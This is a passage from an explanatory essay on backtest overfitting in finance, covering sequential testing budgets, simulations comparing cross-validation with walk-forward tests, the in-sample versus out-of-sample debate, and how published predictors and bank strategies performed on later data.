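*Backtesting Trading Strategies with GAN To Avoid Overfitting* (2022) points out another limit, that the method applies only to choosing one strategy from several. Because it compares ranks, it also doesn't show whether the chosen strategy makes money. In a bad market, a strategy could rank above the median in every split and lose money in all of them.

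### Searches that never end

All these methods assume that the search is over. In practice, researchers check interim results, drop weak rules, add new ones and keep testing if the results are close to significant. Each check gives a worthless rule another chance to appear significant.

In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a reusable holdout, which limits how much each test reveals about the holdout data. If a model's holdout score is close to its score on the development data, the researcher learns only that the two agree. If they differ clearly, the researcher sees the holdout score with random noise added, and the method allows only a limited number of such disagreements. The idea comes from methods for protecting privacy in databases. The reusable holdout's guarantee assumes independent observations, a serious restriction for time series.

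Benhamou, Ohana and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Stop the Backtest Yet?*, developed a test for trading rules that allows an unlimited number of looks. Before a rule enters the test, the researcher or AI agent has to freeze its code, settings and cost assumptions. Only later returns count. Each day's return, after costs, is divided by a scale fixed in advance and cut off at −1 and 1, which gives a score Y. The test then places an imaginary bet on the rule. It starts with a fortune of 1 and stakes a fraction b each day:

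fortune = (1 + bY₁) × (1 + bY₂) × (1 + bY₃) × …

If the rule's expected score is never positive, the bet is at best fair, so the average fortune can't rise above 1. If a researcher promotes a rule when its fortune reaches 20, a worthless rule therefore has at most a 5 percent chance of ever being promoted, however long the researcher watches. To avoid choosing the stake in hindsight, Benhamou and colleagues average five fortunes, each with a different fixed stake between 2.5 and 35 percent.

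A testing budget extends this to many rules. Each rule receives a share of the budget when it enters, and all the shares ever given out can total at most 1. To be promoted, a rule needs a fortune of 20 divided by its share. With 24 rules and equal shares, each needs 20 × 24, or 480. Each rule then has at most a 5/24 percent chance of being falsely promoted, and the chance of any false promotion among the 24 is at most 5 percent. The shares can be unequal, and an agent may use past results to decide which rules to enter and how much budget to give them. Dropping a rule doesn't return its share, because the rule has already had a chance to be promoted. Changing a setting creates a new rule, which needs its own share.

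Benhamou and colleagues tested the method on 24 combinations of a calendar rule, such as trading only on Mondays, with a group of funds or industries. They created 3,000 artificial histories by randomly reversing the sign of each day's returns from January 2015 to May 2026. Each reversal applied to all the rules at once, which kept their correlations but removed any real predictability. A researcher who repeatedly ran an ordinary 5 percent test would have promoted at least one worthless rule in 94.5 percent of the histories, while the funded test promoted none in any of them.

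That zero may overstate how strict the test is in other cases, because trading costs gave the worthless rules a negative expected score in most cases. Even when the budget was not split and each rule needed a fortune of only 20, the false promotion rate was 0.7 percent. A separate, more demanding simulation used random series with an expected score of exactly zero. In each of 3,000 runs, an agent watched 32 series and entered those with the best recent results, usually about ten. Repeated ordinary tests led to a false promotion in 93 percent of the runs. That rate fell to 18.4 percent when every series had its own threshold of 20, and to 1.77 percent (53 runs) with the funded test.

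### The cost in power

A fortune of 480 takes a long time to build. To measure how long, Benhamou and colleagues gave one of the 24 rules a real advantage in 1,500 artificial histories, each covering 2,868 trading days, or a little over 11 years.

| Real advantage per year, before costs | Histories in which the rule was promoted | Median trading days to promotion |
|---|---|---|
| 4.8% | 0% | – |
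| 9.6% | 7.7% | 2,568 |
| 14.4% | 70.1% | 2,327 |
| 19.2% | 99.3% | 1,743 |
| 28.8% | 100% | 1,049 |

A rule that earned almost 10 percent a year before costs would usually not have been promoted within 11 years, and a rule with a 14 percent advantage typically took about nine. Repeated ordinary tests detected the 14 percent advantage in 125 days, but they also wrongly detected an advantage in 23 percent of the histories in which the rule had none. Allowing the test to stop early did not make it less likely to detect the 14 percent advantage. A version that looked only once, on the last day, detected it slightly less often than the version that could stop early, in 67.1 percent of the histories.

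The budget also does not account for correlation between rules. Fifty near-copies of one rule use up 50 shares of it, whereas under the Reality Check they would count as little more than one trial. Benhamou and colleagues accept that this makes the test conservative when an agent proposes many similar variants.

On the actual returns, none of the 24 calendar rules came close to promotion. The largest fortune any of them reached was 1.93. In January 2016, repeated ordinary tests would have promoted one of them, a rule that traded industry portfolios around the January effect. That rule lost 0.9 percent a year over the full period.

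### Why a rolling version loses the guarantee

A promotion is evidence that a rule had merit at some time after it entered the test. The fortune is cumulative, so a rule that did very well in its early years can still have a high fortune long after it stopped working. An investor might therefore prefer to multiply only the most recent factors, as a rolling window drops old data.

Computing the product over only a rolling window of recent days destroys the guarantee, because old losses drop out and a worthless rule gets endless new attempts. Suppose the rule's daily score is 1 or −1 with equal probability, the stake is 35 percent, and the window is ten days. Ten wins in a row give a fortune of 1.35¹⁰, just over the threshold of 20. Such a run takes 2,046 days to appear on average, or about eight years of trading, so the rule is certain to reach the threshold eventually. With the full product,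 the chance that it ever does so is at most 5 percent.

Benhamou and colleagues instead let promotions expire and treat each renewal as a new test with its own share of the budget. The shares must shrink to keep the total below 1, so renewals become harder. Under one schedule they suggest, each of 24 rules would need a fortune of about 790 in its first test, 3,160 in its second and 7,110 in its third.

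### What the tests need from their users

All of these corrections depend on a complete list of the models tried. The Reality Check and the PBO require the results of every model, the DSR requires the number of models and the spread of their results, and the sequential test requires each rule to be included before its returns arrive.

A list of the models tried usually leaves out other people's trials, but White's method lets researchers combine their searches. If they use the same data, benchmark, test dates and random numbers for the bootstrap, each team only needs to pass on the best score so far and the maximum from each artificial history, which makes 501 numbers for 500 histories. The next team can then continue the test without seeing the earlier models. However, the researchers have to cooperate from the start, and the method can't recover trials that nobody recorded.

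Even when every model tried is listed, a model can pass any of these tests if its backtest used information from the future. A complete list also doesn't protect against later changes in how the data behave. White's proofs assume that the data are stationary, meaning that their statistical behaviour stays the same over time. The bootstrap builds its artificial histories from past months, and the PBO checks one part of the past against another, so neither can show that a relation will end in the future.

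## Simulations: which validation methods recover a known answer

On real data, nobody knows how good a model truly is, so nobody can check a validation method's estimate against the truth. In a simulation, the researcher generates the data and therefore knows how predictable they are, so can apply each validation method and compare its estimate with the true value. Repeating this on a thousand artificial histories shows whether a method's estimates are too high or too low on average and how much they vary.

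### An overfitting simulator

The simplest known answer is that nothing is predictable. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2016), in *Backtest overfitting in financial markets*, describe an online tool that searches random prices for the same kind of monthly trading rule as in their earlier experiment with 8,800 rules. The tool draws daily returns with a mean of zero and turns them into prices. It tries every combination of entry day, holding period, loss limit and direction of the bet on the first half of the data, then applies the rule with the highest Sharpe ratio to the second half.

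In the example that Bailey and colleagues show, the tool tries 20,240 rules on 1,152 days of random prices, about four and a half years. The best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.59 on the first half, or 3.4 standard errors above zero. On the second half its ratio was −0.18, close to the known answer of zero, which is the true ratio for every rule in this simulation. The loss that they stress was luck, because a ratio measured over four and a half years has a standard error of almost 0.5, and another set of random prices could easily have given a small profit.

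The tool also calculates the winner's Deflated Sharpe Ratio, which was 0.37 in a sample printout for the same settings. The usual requirement is 0.95, so this correction would have rejected the rule without any new data.

A second tool, the Tenure Maker, does the same for academic forecasting models. It generates 1,250 random returns and searches for a regression that predicts them from their own past, using lags, rolling sums, and powers and products of these. The Sharpe ratios tend to be even higher than for the trading rules because the terms can be combined in so many ways. Bailey and colleagues conclude that most strategies in academic journals are probably overfit. The simulation shows that overfitting is easy, but it can't establish their conclusion because it doesn't measure how often researchers overfit.

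Random data are also useful for checking a researcher's own procedure. Nikolopoulos proposes running the complete workflow, including the search, on artificial data with no predictability. If it reports significant walk-forward results there, its results on real data deserve no trust either. (One such result could be chance, so the check needs many artificial data sets.)

Artificial data should be as likely to mislead as real data. *4Cast Lab* (2026), which describes a forecasting program, includes a test in which the target is a random walk with drift and the five predictors are random walks unrelated to it. Random walks often appear related over a few hundred months even when they are not. The test uses 100 data sets of 300 months each. The best possible forecast comes from the random walk model with drift, so any model the program identifies as better is a false discovery.

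### The dispute over chronological order

Researchers can use pure noise to expose false discoveries, but they also want to know which method best measures a model that works. The main alternative to a walk-forward test is K-fold cross-validation. It divides the record into K equal parts, fits the model on all but one, tests it on the remaining part, and repeats until every part has been tested on. The shuffled version assigns months to the parts at random, while the blocked version keeps consecutive months together. With the 240-month record split into five parts, each model trains on 192 months, and the tests together cover all 240.

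*Interpretable Hypothesis-Driven Trading* calls walk-forward testing the "gold standard" because a strategy must repeatedly perform well using only what was known at the time. Its own test had 34 periods. Supporters of cross-validation answer that all those periods come from a single historical path. Walk-forward testing also never scores the earliest months, and it fits its first models on very little data.

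Its estimates are noisy as a result. Paskaramoorthy, van Zyl and Gebbie (2025), in *The bias of IID resampled backtests for rolling-window mean-variance portfolios*, calculate that a researcher needs about 400 months (33 years) of data to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.5 between the annual Sharpe ratios of two strategies. Most investors would consider a difference of that size large.

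Cross-validation uses the data more fully, but it trains on later months to forecast earlier ones. Li proves that the harm from this depends on how close the later training data are to the test data, not on the amount of later data. In the pure-noise simulation with overlapping outcomes, the correlation between forecasts and outcomes was 0.32 with shuffled five-fold cross-validation and 0.004 with the blocked version, which used the same amount of later data. After shuffling, nearly every test example has neighbours in the training set whose outcomes share most of its returns, while with blocks only the examples near the edges have such neighbours.

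If a series' dependence on its past fades quickly, a purge gap on both sides of each test block makes cross-validation almost harmless. Li adds that no gap can help when the behaviour of the series changes, because a model trained on later data has already been fitted to the new conditions.

### When ordinary cross-validation is valid

Even shuffled cross-validation is sound for purely autoregressive models, which forecast a series only from its own past values, as long as the model's errors are uncorrelated with each other. Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018) prove this in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series*.

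Suppose each month's value depends on the previous three, plus some fresh noise, and the model uses the previous five. The model includes everything that matters, so its errors are just the noise. The noise in months 99 and 101 doesn't help predict the noise in month 100, so leaving out month 100 at random is a fair test. If the model uses only the previous month, its errors at neighbouring dates are related, and training on those dates can give the model information about the month being tested.

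The condition is easier to meet with a model that is too large than with one that is too small, which suits machine learning. Rob Hyndman, who co-wrote the paper, said in R-bloggers' *cross validation for time series* (2016) that the method works for autoregressions, including many machine learning approaches, and he added it to a widely used forecasting package. But the proof doesn't cover many financial backtests, because they use predictors other than past values of the series, or overlapping outcomes, as in Li's simulation, where the errors are correlated by construction.

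Bergmeir and Benítez, in *On the use of cross-validation for time series predictor evaluation* (2012), compared cross-validation with the traditional practice of reserving the end of each series for testing. Cross-validation gave more accurate estimates on stationary series. They found no practical problem with the shuffled version but recommended the blocked one. Bergmeir and colleagues later generated 1,000 series of 200 values from each of three stationary processes, and cross-validation was again more accurate when the model was correctly specified.

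### Stationary and changing series

Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019), in *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, thought these comparisons were unfair in two ways. Cross-validation averaged results over several test sets, while the alternative used only one holdout at the end of the series. The series were also all stationary, which real ones often aren't.

One study compared 11 methods, including several walk-forward designs and a "repeated holdout". The repeated holdout picks ten dates at random and, for each, trains on the preceding 60 percent of the record and tests on the next 10 percent. The test windows usually overlap, because they all fall in the last 40 percent of the record, which has room for only four separate windows.

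Cerqueira and colleagues applied each validation method to only the first 70 percent of a series to estimate the error that a model fitted on all of that data would make on the remaining 30 percent. They ranked the methods by how far their estimates were from the actual error. They used the same three kinds of simulated series as Bergmeir and colleagues, with 1,000 runs of each, and 62 real series, of which a statistical test classified 31 as stationary.

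| Series | Most accurate methods | Least accurate methods |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, each value depends on the last three | Walk-forward in blocks, with a gap | Single holdout |
| Simulated, each value depends on the last shock | Blocked cross-validation with a gap | Walk-forward |
| Simulated, seasonal | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Real, stationary (31 series) | Shuffled cross-validation, then repeated holdout | – |
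| Real, changing (31 series) | Single and repeated holdout | Shuffled cross-validation among them |

The second half of the table shows the best-known result, that cross-validation works better for stationary series and chronological tests work better for changing ones. Across the real series, cross-validation tended to underestimate the error, while chronological methods tended to overestimate it. A researcher who fears an inflated backtest may prefer an overestimate.

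The first two simulated worlds in the table are both stationary, yet the best and worst methods nearly swap places between them, with walk-forward designs doing best in one and worst in the other. Cross-validation therefore won the earlier comparison partly because its rival, a single holdout, was weak. Cerqueira and colleagues also varied the length of the simulated series from 100 to 3,000 values and found no noticeable effect on the errors, which is surprising if cross-validation's main advantage is that it saves data.

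Average ranks don't show how large the differences between methods were, and the ranks varied a lot from series to series. For the real series, the "true" error comes from a single stretch of later data, so it is noisy. That comparison also favors a holdout, because its test data are closest in time to that stretch. The real series were half-hourly, hourly or daily and typically had a few thousand values, far more than the 240-month record. Each method only had to estimate the error of one given model, so the study does not show which method best resists data snooping when a researcher compares thousands of models.

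### Combinatorial purged cross-validation

Marcos López de Prado designed combinatorial purged cross-validation to answer the complaint that a walk-forward test follows a single path. On the 240-month record it could go like this:

1. Cut the record into six groups of 40 consecutive months.
2. Pick two groups for testing and train on the other four. Leave purge gaps around the test months, and also drop a few months after each test group (an embargo), since the effects of test events may linger.
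3. Repeat this for all 15 ways of picking two groups. Each group is then in the test set five times.
4. Join the forecasts into five paths, each of which covers all 240 months once.
5. Calculate the Sharpe ratio of each path, and look at their spread as well as their average.

Holding out k of N groups at a time gives "N choose k" splits, and the number of paths is the number of splits times k/N.

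All five paths contain the same 240 months of returns and differ only in which data the models trained on. Any two models that forecast the same group share three of their four training groups. The spread across paths therefore shows how sensitive the results are to the training data, not how much luck there was in the returns. A trading rule with fixed settings has nothing to fit, so its five paths are identical and their spread is zero, however lucky the rule was.

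The probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) is also estimated from recombined blocks of the record, and *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties* objects that recombining them only partly preserves the time order. The same objection applies here, because in the six-group example only one of the 15 splits, the one testing the last two groups, trains entirely on earlier data.

The main evidence for combinatorial purged cross-validation is a 2024 simulation study by Arian, Norouzi and Seco. They generated artificial prices with changing volatility, sudden jumps and switches between market regimes. The combinatorial method had a lower PBO and a better Deflated Sharpe Ratio than ordinary and purged K-fold cross-validation, and especially than walk-forward testing. *Interpretable Hypothesis-Driven Trading* cites the study as showing that the combinatorial method is better at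 limiting overfitting, but still calls walk-forward the industry standard for realistic simulation.

Those two measures make the result less decisive than it sounds. In a simulation, the researcher knows the true performance and can measure how far each estimate is from it, but neither the PBO nor the Deflated Sharpe Ratio measures that distance. The Deflated Sharpe Ratio also rises with the amount of test data. A method that averages over more of the record will tend to look stable on both measures, whether or not its estimate is right for the future. The simulated market also keeps switching between the same few regimes, which makes it stationary in the long run, so later data are a fair guide to earlier months. The study therefore supports using the combinatorial method to choose among models when old conditions return, but it is weak evidence about a market that enters new conditions.

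### Shuffling the months of a portfolio backtest

If chronological order mattered little, a researcher could even shuffle all the months, run an ordinary rolling-window backtest on the shuffled record, and repeat this many times. Paskaramoorthy and colleagues measured how wrong the result would be for a common strategy that estimates an asset's average return and variance from the last 60 months and invests more when the average is high relative to the variance.

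Shuffling changes the answer because the strategy makes part of its profit from persistence. If good months tend to follow good months, a high average over the last 60 months is a signal to invest. Shuffling destroys that signal, so the average profit looks too low. The variance also looks too low, for related reasons, and the two errors partly cancel in the Sharpe ratio.

To measure the remaining error, they simulated 1,000 histories of 480 months for each of 153 artificial assets, with properties taken from American share portfolios between 1972 and 2023. They ran the backtest twice on each history, once with the months in their original order and once with them shuffled. For the median asset, the average error in the Sharpe ratio was 0.09 times the standard error of an ordinary backtest. When they simulated clustered volatility, as found in real markets, the median was 0.16, and 95 percent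 of the assets had an error of 0.33 or less.

A bias of a third of a standard error is small compared with the noise in one backtest. By itself, it would raise the typical total error by only about 5 percent, so a modest reduction in noise would offset it. But averaging over many shuffles can't remove the luck in the returns, because every shuffle uses the same months. The bias also doesn't shrink as the record grows, while the standard error does. With 40 assets instead of one, the bias was about three times as large relative to the standard error. Shuffling ten-month blocks instead of single months achieved most of the bias reduction possible with blocks of any length.

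The result applies to strategies that depend little on timing, and Paskaramoorthy and colleagues assume stationarity. If a strategy's entire profit came from following trends, shuffling would remove what the researcher wants to measure.

### In-sample or out-of-sample tests?

All these methods keep some data out of the fitting, and some econometricians question whether that is worthwhile. Francis Diebold, who helped invent the standard test for comparing forecasts, has asked why anyone would run such comparisons on past data when splitting the sample wastes data.

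The usual answer is that out-of-sample tests are harder to fool. Hansen and Timmermann, in *Comment* (2015), a response to Diebold, worked out how much harder. Suppose a researcher adds one useless predictor to a benchmark regression. Measured in units of the error variance, the reduction in the sum of squared errors is

in-sample: Z₁²

out-of-sample: 2Z₁Z₂ − Z₂²

Here Z₁ and Z₂ are independent standard normal draws. Z₁ is the chance relation between the predictor and the outcome in the data used for scoring, and Z₂ is the same relation in separate training data. In-sample, the useless predictor always improves the fit, by 1 on average. Out-of-sample, it makes the forecasts worse by 1 on average and beats the benchmark only about 35 percent of the time. With k useless predictors, the averages are k and −k, so adding more of them makes out-of-sample forecasts worse on average.

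Hansen and Timmermann then simulated a search, using 50 observations and 100,000 repetitions. The researcher tries every model with a given number of predictors from a pool of useless ones. A false discovery occurs when the best model exceeds the level that a single in-sample model would exceed 5 percent of the time. In-sample, the chance of a false discovery is above 70 percent once the pool contains 25 predictors. Out-of-sample, a researcher who uses four predictors at a time needs a pool of 20, which gives 4,845 models, before that chance reaches 5 percent.

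That protects against a researcher who tries a few dozen models by hand, but a computer can try 4,845 in minutes. The protection also comes from the disadvantage that estimation error gives larger models. Hansen and Timmermann point out that the protection weakens if the researcher uses a test that compensates for this disadvantage, as some popular tests do. A researcher can also mine out-of-sample results in other ways, such as by searching for a favourable split point.

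Atsushi Inoue and Lutz Kilian argued in 2005 that in-sample tests are usually better than out-of-sample tests. If the critical values account for the search, an in-sample test is no more prone to false discoveries, and it has more power because it uses the whole record. Hansen and Timmermann agree that in-sample tests have more power to detect whether a predictor has any effect at all. They defend out-of-sample tests as a way to measure how well a method would have forecast with the data available at the time. If the relation is unstable, out-of-sample tests can also show when the method worked and when it failed.

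A calculation with the same formulas shows both sides of the argument. The in-sample test fits one regression to the whole record. The out-of-sample test estimates the predictor's coefficient on the first half of the record and compares squared errors on the second half. Suppose both tests have a false discovery rate of exactly 5 percent, and the effect is just strong enough that the in-sample test detects it 80 percent of the time if it lasts throughout the record.

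| When the relation holds | In-sample test detects it | Out-of-sample test detects it |
|---|---|---|
| Both halves | 80% | 63% |
| First half only | 29% | 6% |
| Second half only | 29% | 25% |

When the relation is stable, Inoue and Kilian are right that splitting the record reduces power, here by 17 percentage points. When the relation ended halfway through, the in-sample test still finds it 29 percent of the time. That finding is correct about the past, but a forecaster who acted on it would lose. The out-of-sample test finds such a relation hardly more often than it finds one for a useless predictor. It is no better at finding a relation that began only in the second half, because that relation is absent from the training data.

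Hansen and Timmermann recommend reporting both results. A model that forecasts well out-of-sample but fits poorly in-sample is more likely to have been lucky.

### How the ranking depends on the simulated world

A small example shows why simulations disagree about validation methods. Suppose the forecast for each month is the average of the training data, and the true average jumps once, after month 180 of the 240-month record. The jump adds to the squared forecast error. The table shows this added error as it would be measured under each method, as a share of the squared jump, ignoring noise.

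| Validation method | Extra error reported |
|---|---|
| Shuffled cross-validation, all 240 months | 0.19 |
| Walk-forward, expanding window, months 61–240 | 0.25 |
| Walk-forward, expanding window, months 181–240 only | 0.75 |
| Single holdout, months 181–240 | 1.00 |

The final model averages all 240 months, a quarter of which are at the new level. If the new level lasts, the true extra error for month 241 is 0.56. Cross-validation underestimates this error and the holdout overestimates it, as Cerqueira and colleagues also found in real series. The walk-forward test on the last 60 months comes closest. But if the average returns to its old level after month 240, the true extra error is 0.06, and cross-validation comes closest. If there was never a jump, all four methods are about right on average, and cross-validation has the advantage of testing the most months.

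Whoever writes the simulation chooses which of these futures follows, and that choice strongly affects which method performs best. A thousand repetitions make the ranking precise for the simulated process, but they don't measure how often real series behave like it.

The change can also be the arrival of new series rather than a jump. *Series-wise Cross-validation for Global Time Series Forecasting* (2026) studied models that learn from many series at once, such as the sales of thousands of products. It compared validation on later dates with validation on whole held-out series. Holding out whole series led to better forecasts when the final test included series new to the model. Without new series, holding out later dates led to the most accurate forecasts, although several of the methods that hold out whole series still gave less optimistic error estimates.

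## Historical records: how winning backtests fared on later data

Many backtests are now old enough to check against later data. For example, anyone can take a rule that looked good in 1986 and see what it earned afterwards.

Data that arrive after a researcher has fixed a rule can't have influenced the choice of rule, however many versions the researcher tried. A holdout from old data is weaker evidence. Arnott, Harvey and Markowitz argue that only live trading is truly out of sample, because researchers have lived through the holdout period and remember which markets rose. Cooper and Gulen (2006), in *Is Time-Series-Based Predictability Evident in Real Time?*, see the same problem across a whole field, where researchers usually discover a predictor and test it "out of sample" on much the same years.

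New data arrive slowly, so an annual Sharpe ratio still has a standard error of about 0.3 after ten years.

### Four explanations for a decline

When a winning rule does worse on later data, the decline alone doesn't show why. The usual explanations differ on when the decline should begin and which rules it should affect most.

| Explanation | When the decline should begin | Rules that should decline most |
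|---|---|---|
| Selection: the rule was partly lucky | As soon as the data used to choose it end | Those picked from the largest searches |
| Trading by others who learned of the rule | When they learn of it | Those that are cheapest to trade |
| Costs that the backtest left out | When real trading starts, and only in returns after costs | Those that trade most often |
| A changed world | When conditions change, whether or not anyone has published the rule | Those that relied on the old conditions |

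Several of these explanations can be true at once. Selection is the only one in which the lost profit never existed. If other traders competed the profit away, for example, the backtest may have been an accurate account of the past.

### A century of the Dow Jones index

The classic study of this kind is *Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap* (Sullivan, Timmermann and White, 1999). It builds on a 1992 paper in which Brock, Lakonishok and LeBaron applied 26 trading rules to daily values of the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies' shares, from 1897 to 1986. All 26 rules beat the benchmark of staying out of the market.

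Brock and colleagues had not searched widely, but investors had been trying out rules for a century, and those that happened to work had become popular. Sullivan and colleagues therefore tried to reconstruct the larger set from which the popular rules might have come. They collected 7,846 rules of kinds that investors had known for much of the period, such as buying when the index rises above its recent average or its highest level of the last n days. These rules were much more varied than the original 26, in which a principal component analysis found 11 distinct, non-negligible patterns, compared with 196 in a random sample of 500 of the new rules.

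The table shows the best of the 7,846 rules in each period, picked with hindsight. The corrected p-value comes from White's Reality Check and accounts for the search through all the rules, while the naive p-value does not.

| Data | Best rule's return per year | Naive p-value | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones, 1897–1986 | 18.7% | below 0.002 | below 0.002 |
| Dow Jones, 1987–1996 | 14.4% | 0.004 | 0.341 |
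| S&P 500 futures, 1984–1996 | 9.4% | 0.042 | 0.908 |

Over the original 90 years, the best rule was to buy when the index was above its five-day average and bet on a fall when it was below. Its result survived the correction for all 7,846 rules. So did the result of the best rule in each of the four shorter periods into which Brock and colleagues had divided the record. Data snooping within this set of rules therefore can't explain the historical profits.

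The five-day rule then earned 2.8 percent a year from 1987 to 1996, with a p-value of 0.32. That p-value implies a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so the 16-point drop from the earlier average is too large to blame on bad luck alone. The best rule for those ten years, chosen with hindsight, earned 14.4 percent a year. It made only six trades and held shares about 95 percent of the time during a long boom, so its return is poor evidence that it could time the market.

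Futures contracts on the S&P 500 were a more realistic test because they are cheap to trade and make it easy to bet on a fall. When Sullivan and colleagues ranked the rules by Sharpe ratio instead of return, the best rule had a naive p-value below 0.002, but its p-value was 0.987 after correcting for the search. A researcher who reported only that rule would have had a seemingly overwhelming result, even though a search of this size nearly always finds a rule at least as good by luck.

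They also ran a walk-forward version, which each day followed the rule that had earned the most up to the day before. Over the full century it made 14.9 percent a year, close to the 17.2 percent earned by the best rule in hindsight, but on the futures it lost 5.5 percent a year. Selecting rules only on earlier data had worked for decades, but it did not prevent losses when the pattern stopped.

It is unclear whether an investor could have earned the early profits. Over the full century the five-day rule traded 63 times a year, so a cost of 0.27 percent per trade would have wiped out its return. Sullivan and colleagues think costs were probably higher than this at the start of the century and lower by the end. The index's closing values may also have been partly out of date, because some of its shares had not traded recently. When the researchers delayed every trade by a day to allow for this,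 the best rule over the century earned 7.8 percent a year instead of 17.2. That return was still significant after the correction, but the best Sharpe ratio, 0.34, no longer was.

Sullivan and colleagues consider three explanations for the failure after 1986. The period may have been unusual because of the crash of October 1987, but leaving out that year didn't change the conclusion. Investors may have searched an even larger set of rules than the 7,846, though the missing rules would have to behave very differently from the included ones to matter. The third explanation, which seems the most likely, is that markets became more efficient as computing and trading got cheaper. Publication is unlikely to explain the failure, since a 1935 book had already described trading on moving averages, and such rules kept working on the index for another fifty years. However, the study can't separate the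 effect of competition among traders from that of other changes in the market.

### Out-of-sample tests on familiar data

Researchers could check the Dow Jones rules against a decade of new data. Most tests of whether economic data predict the stock market lack such data, and Cooper and Gulen measured how much freedom that leaves researchers in designing them. They took the data from three earlier papers and ran walk-forward tests with every combination of predictors, such as dividend yields and interest rates, and several training windows. The strategy held shares when a model forecast that they would beat Treasury bills over the next period, and held bills otherwise. The table shows what one dollar grew to.

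| Data | Specifications | Best | Worst | Specification chosen as it went along | Shares held throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American shares, quarterly, 1973–1998 | 508 | $40.03 | $5.68 | $17.08 | $18.99 |
| American shares, monthly, 1964–1992 | 1,533 | $84.25 | $5.58 | $35.22 | $17.55 |
| 13 countries, monthly, 1980–1995 | 39,897 | – | – | $8.92 | $8.70 |

Every model in these searches made its forecasts from earlier data only, so a paper could have reported any of them as an out-of-sample success or failure. Small changes to a model could greatly change its result. The model that produced $84.25 used an expanding window, and the same predictors produced $22.02 with a five-year rolling window. Every window length produced some successful models, and the number of predictors in those models followed no consistent pattern, so the results gave little guidance about which specification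 to trust.

To test how well chance alone could perform, Cooper and Gulen replaced the real predictors with random numbers and repeated the search. In the quarterly data, the best random model from a single search reached 56 to 93 percent of the best real model's performance, depending on the measure. After ten searches, the best random model matched or beat the real one on all five measures. The results held up better in the monthly American data, where the best random model reached only 65 to 96 percent even after 15 searches. The random predictors changed erratically from month to month, whereas real ones such as the dividend yield change slowly, so the experiment doesn't exactly reproduce the research Cooper and Gulen criticise. It does show that a few research teams working on the same data could find this much predictability where there is none.

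A walk-forward test also adds little when the researcher has already picked the model on the full record. In the monthly American data, the model that best fitted the whole period ranked second of 1,533 in the walk-forward test with an expanding window. Both tests used the same years, so the walk-forward test mostly repeated the full-period one.

The second-to-last column of the table shows a fairer test, in which the strategy chose its predictors and window from past data each period. It clearly beat the market only in the monthly American data, and a trading cost of 0.1 percent reduced the $35.22 to $14.44. The apparent success of such strategies in American data may also depend heavily on the 1970s. The gap between $84.25 and $35.22 comes from not knowing the best specification in advance. Even the lower figure may overstate the strategy's performance, because the list of predictors came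 from papers whose authors had seen data from most of the same years.

### What happens to predictors after publication

*Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (McLean and Pontiff, 2016) uses two dates for each published predictor, the end of the original study's data and the day the study appeared, to separate the effect of selection from the effect of others trading on the predictor. McLean and Pontiff collected 97 company characteristics, such as size or recent share price performance, that 80 academic studies had linked to later share returns. For each characteristic, they built a portfolio that bought the fifth of shares with the highest predicted returns and bet against the fifth with the lowest.

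| Period | Average length | Average return per month |
|---|---|---|
| Original sample | 323 months | 0.58% |
| After the sample, before publication | 56 months | 0.40% |
| After publication | 156 months | 0.26% |

McLean and Pontiff estimate that portfolio returns were 26 percent lower after the original sample ended, and 58 percent lower after publication, than they had been during the sample. Between the end of the sample and publication, few investors would have known about the predictor, but any luck in the original result should already have gone. McLean and Pontiff treat 26 percent as an upper limit on the effect of selection, because some investors may have read early drafts and traded on them, which would account for part of the decline. The further 32 percentage points are a lower limit on the effect of publication.

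A general fall in trading costs or a change in the economy can't easily explain the decline in returns after publication. The period after publication always comes last, so returns that were falling over time anyway could look like an effect of publication. But the 80 studies appeared in different years, so in any given month some predictors were already public and others were not. McLean and Pontiff compared predictors within the same month, which removes any change that affected all of them equally, and still found a 53 percent decline after publication.

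Several other findings suggest that investors read the research and traded on it. After publication, trading increased in the portfolios' shares, and so did short selling (borrowing shares and selling them to bet on a fall) of the shares to avoid according to the research. The returns of a newly published predictor began to move more closely with those of other published predictors, as one would expect if the same investors were trading on all of them. After publication, returns were lower for portfolios of large, easily traded shares than for those of shares that are costly or risky to trade. If the original results had been pure luck, they should have vanished in both kinds of shares.

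The timing of the first decline is more puzzling. If luck had inflated returns in the original sample, they should have fallen from the first month after it, yet they stayed about as high for 12 months and declined only later. This may be chance, since one year is a short time even when averaged over 97 portfolios. Another possibility is that researchers who were still writing their papers during those months saw how their predictors were doing and dropped some that failed, which would make the first year part of the selection.

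The predictors with the highest returns in the original sample declined the most. This doesn't help to separate the explanations, because luck is most likely to have inflated those returns, and they would also attract the most money.

Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests*, cites a 2022 study by Falck and colleagues that found a decline of about 43 percent after publication and attributed most of it to overfitting. This decline is within the range of the earlier estimates, so the disagreement is mainly about the cause. The cause matters to an investor with an unpublished rule, because nobody is copying the rule yet but its backtest is as likely as any other to be inflated by selection.

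### Backtests of strategies on sale

Investment banks sell strategies that follow fixed rules and advertise them with backtests. The launch date separates the backtest from the live record. Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez (2016), in *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies*, compared the two for 215 such strategies and found that the Sharpe ratio fell by a median of 73 percent. According to a summary by LeCompte, in *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products*, the strategies came from 15 banks, and their median ratio was 1.20 in the backtests and 0.31 live, between 2005 and 2015. According to the blog MathInvestor, the 215 came from a database of about 3,000, and the average backtest covered 10.7 years.

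Selection alone could produce a fall from 1.20 to 0.31. Over 10.7 years, that difference is about 2.9 standard errors, which is what a bank would expect if it chose the best of roughly 300 independent versions that all had a true ratio of 0.31. That calculation can't show that the banks did so, but the fall was more than 30 percentage points larger for the most complex strategies than for the simplest ones, which supports this explanation. A complex strategy has more settings to adjust, so its designer can try more versions. There is no obvious reason why other traders would copy complex strategies more eagerly than simple ones.

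Studies of live strategies can understate how much performance deteriorates after launch if failed strategies disappear from the data. Lennkh, who later collected data on closures, told the trade publication Risk.net that retired strategies seemed to have deteriorated more after launch than the others (*Banks shelving alternative beta products at increasing pace*). By then, banks had retired two in five of the strategies.

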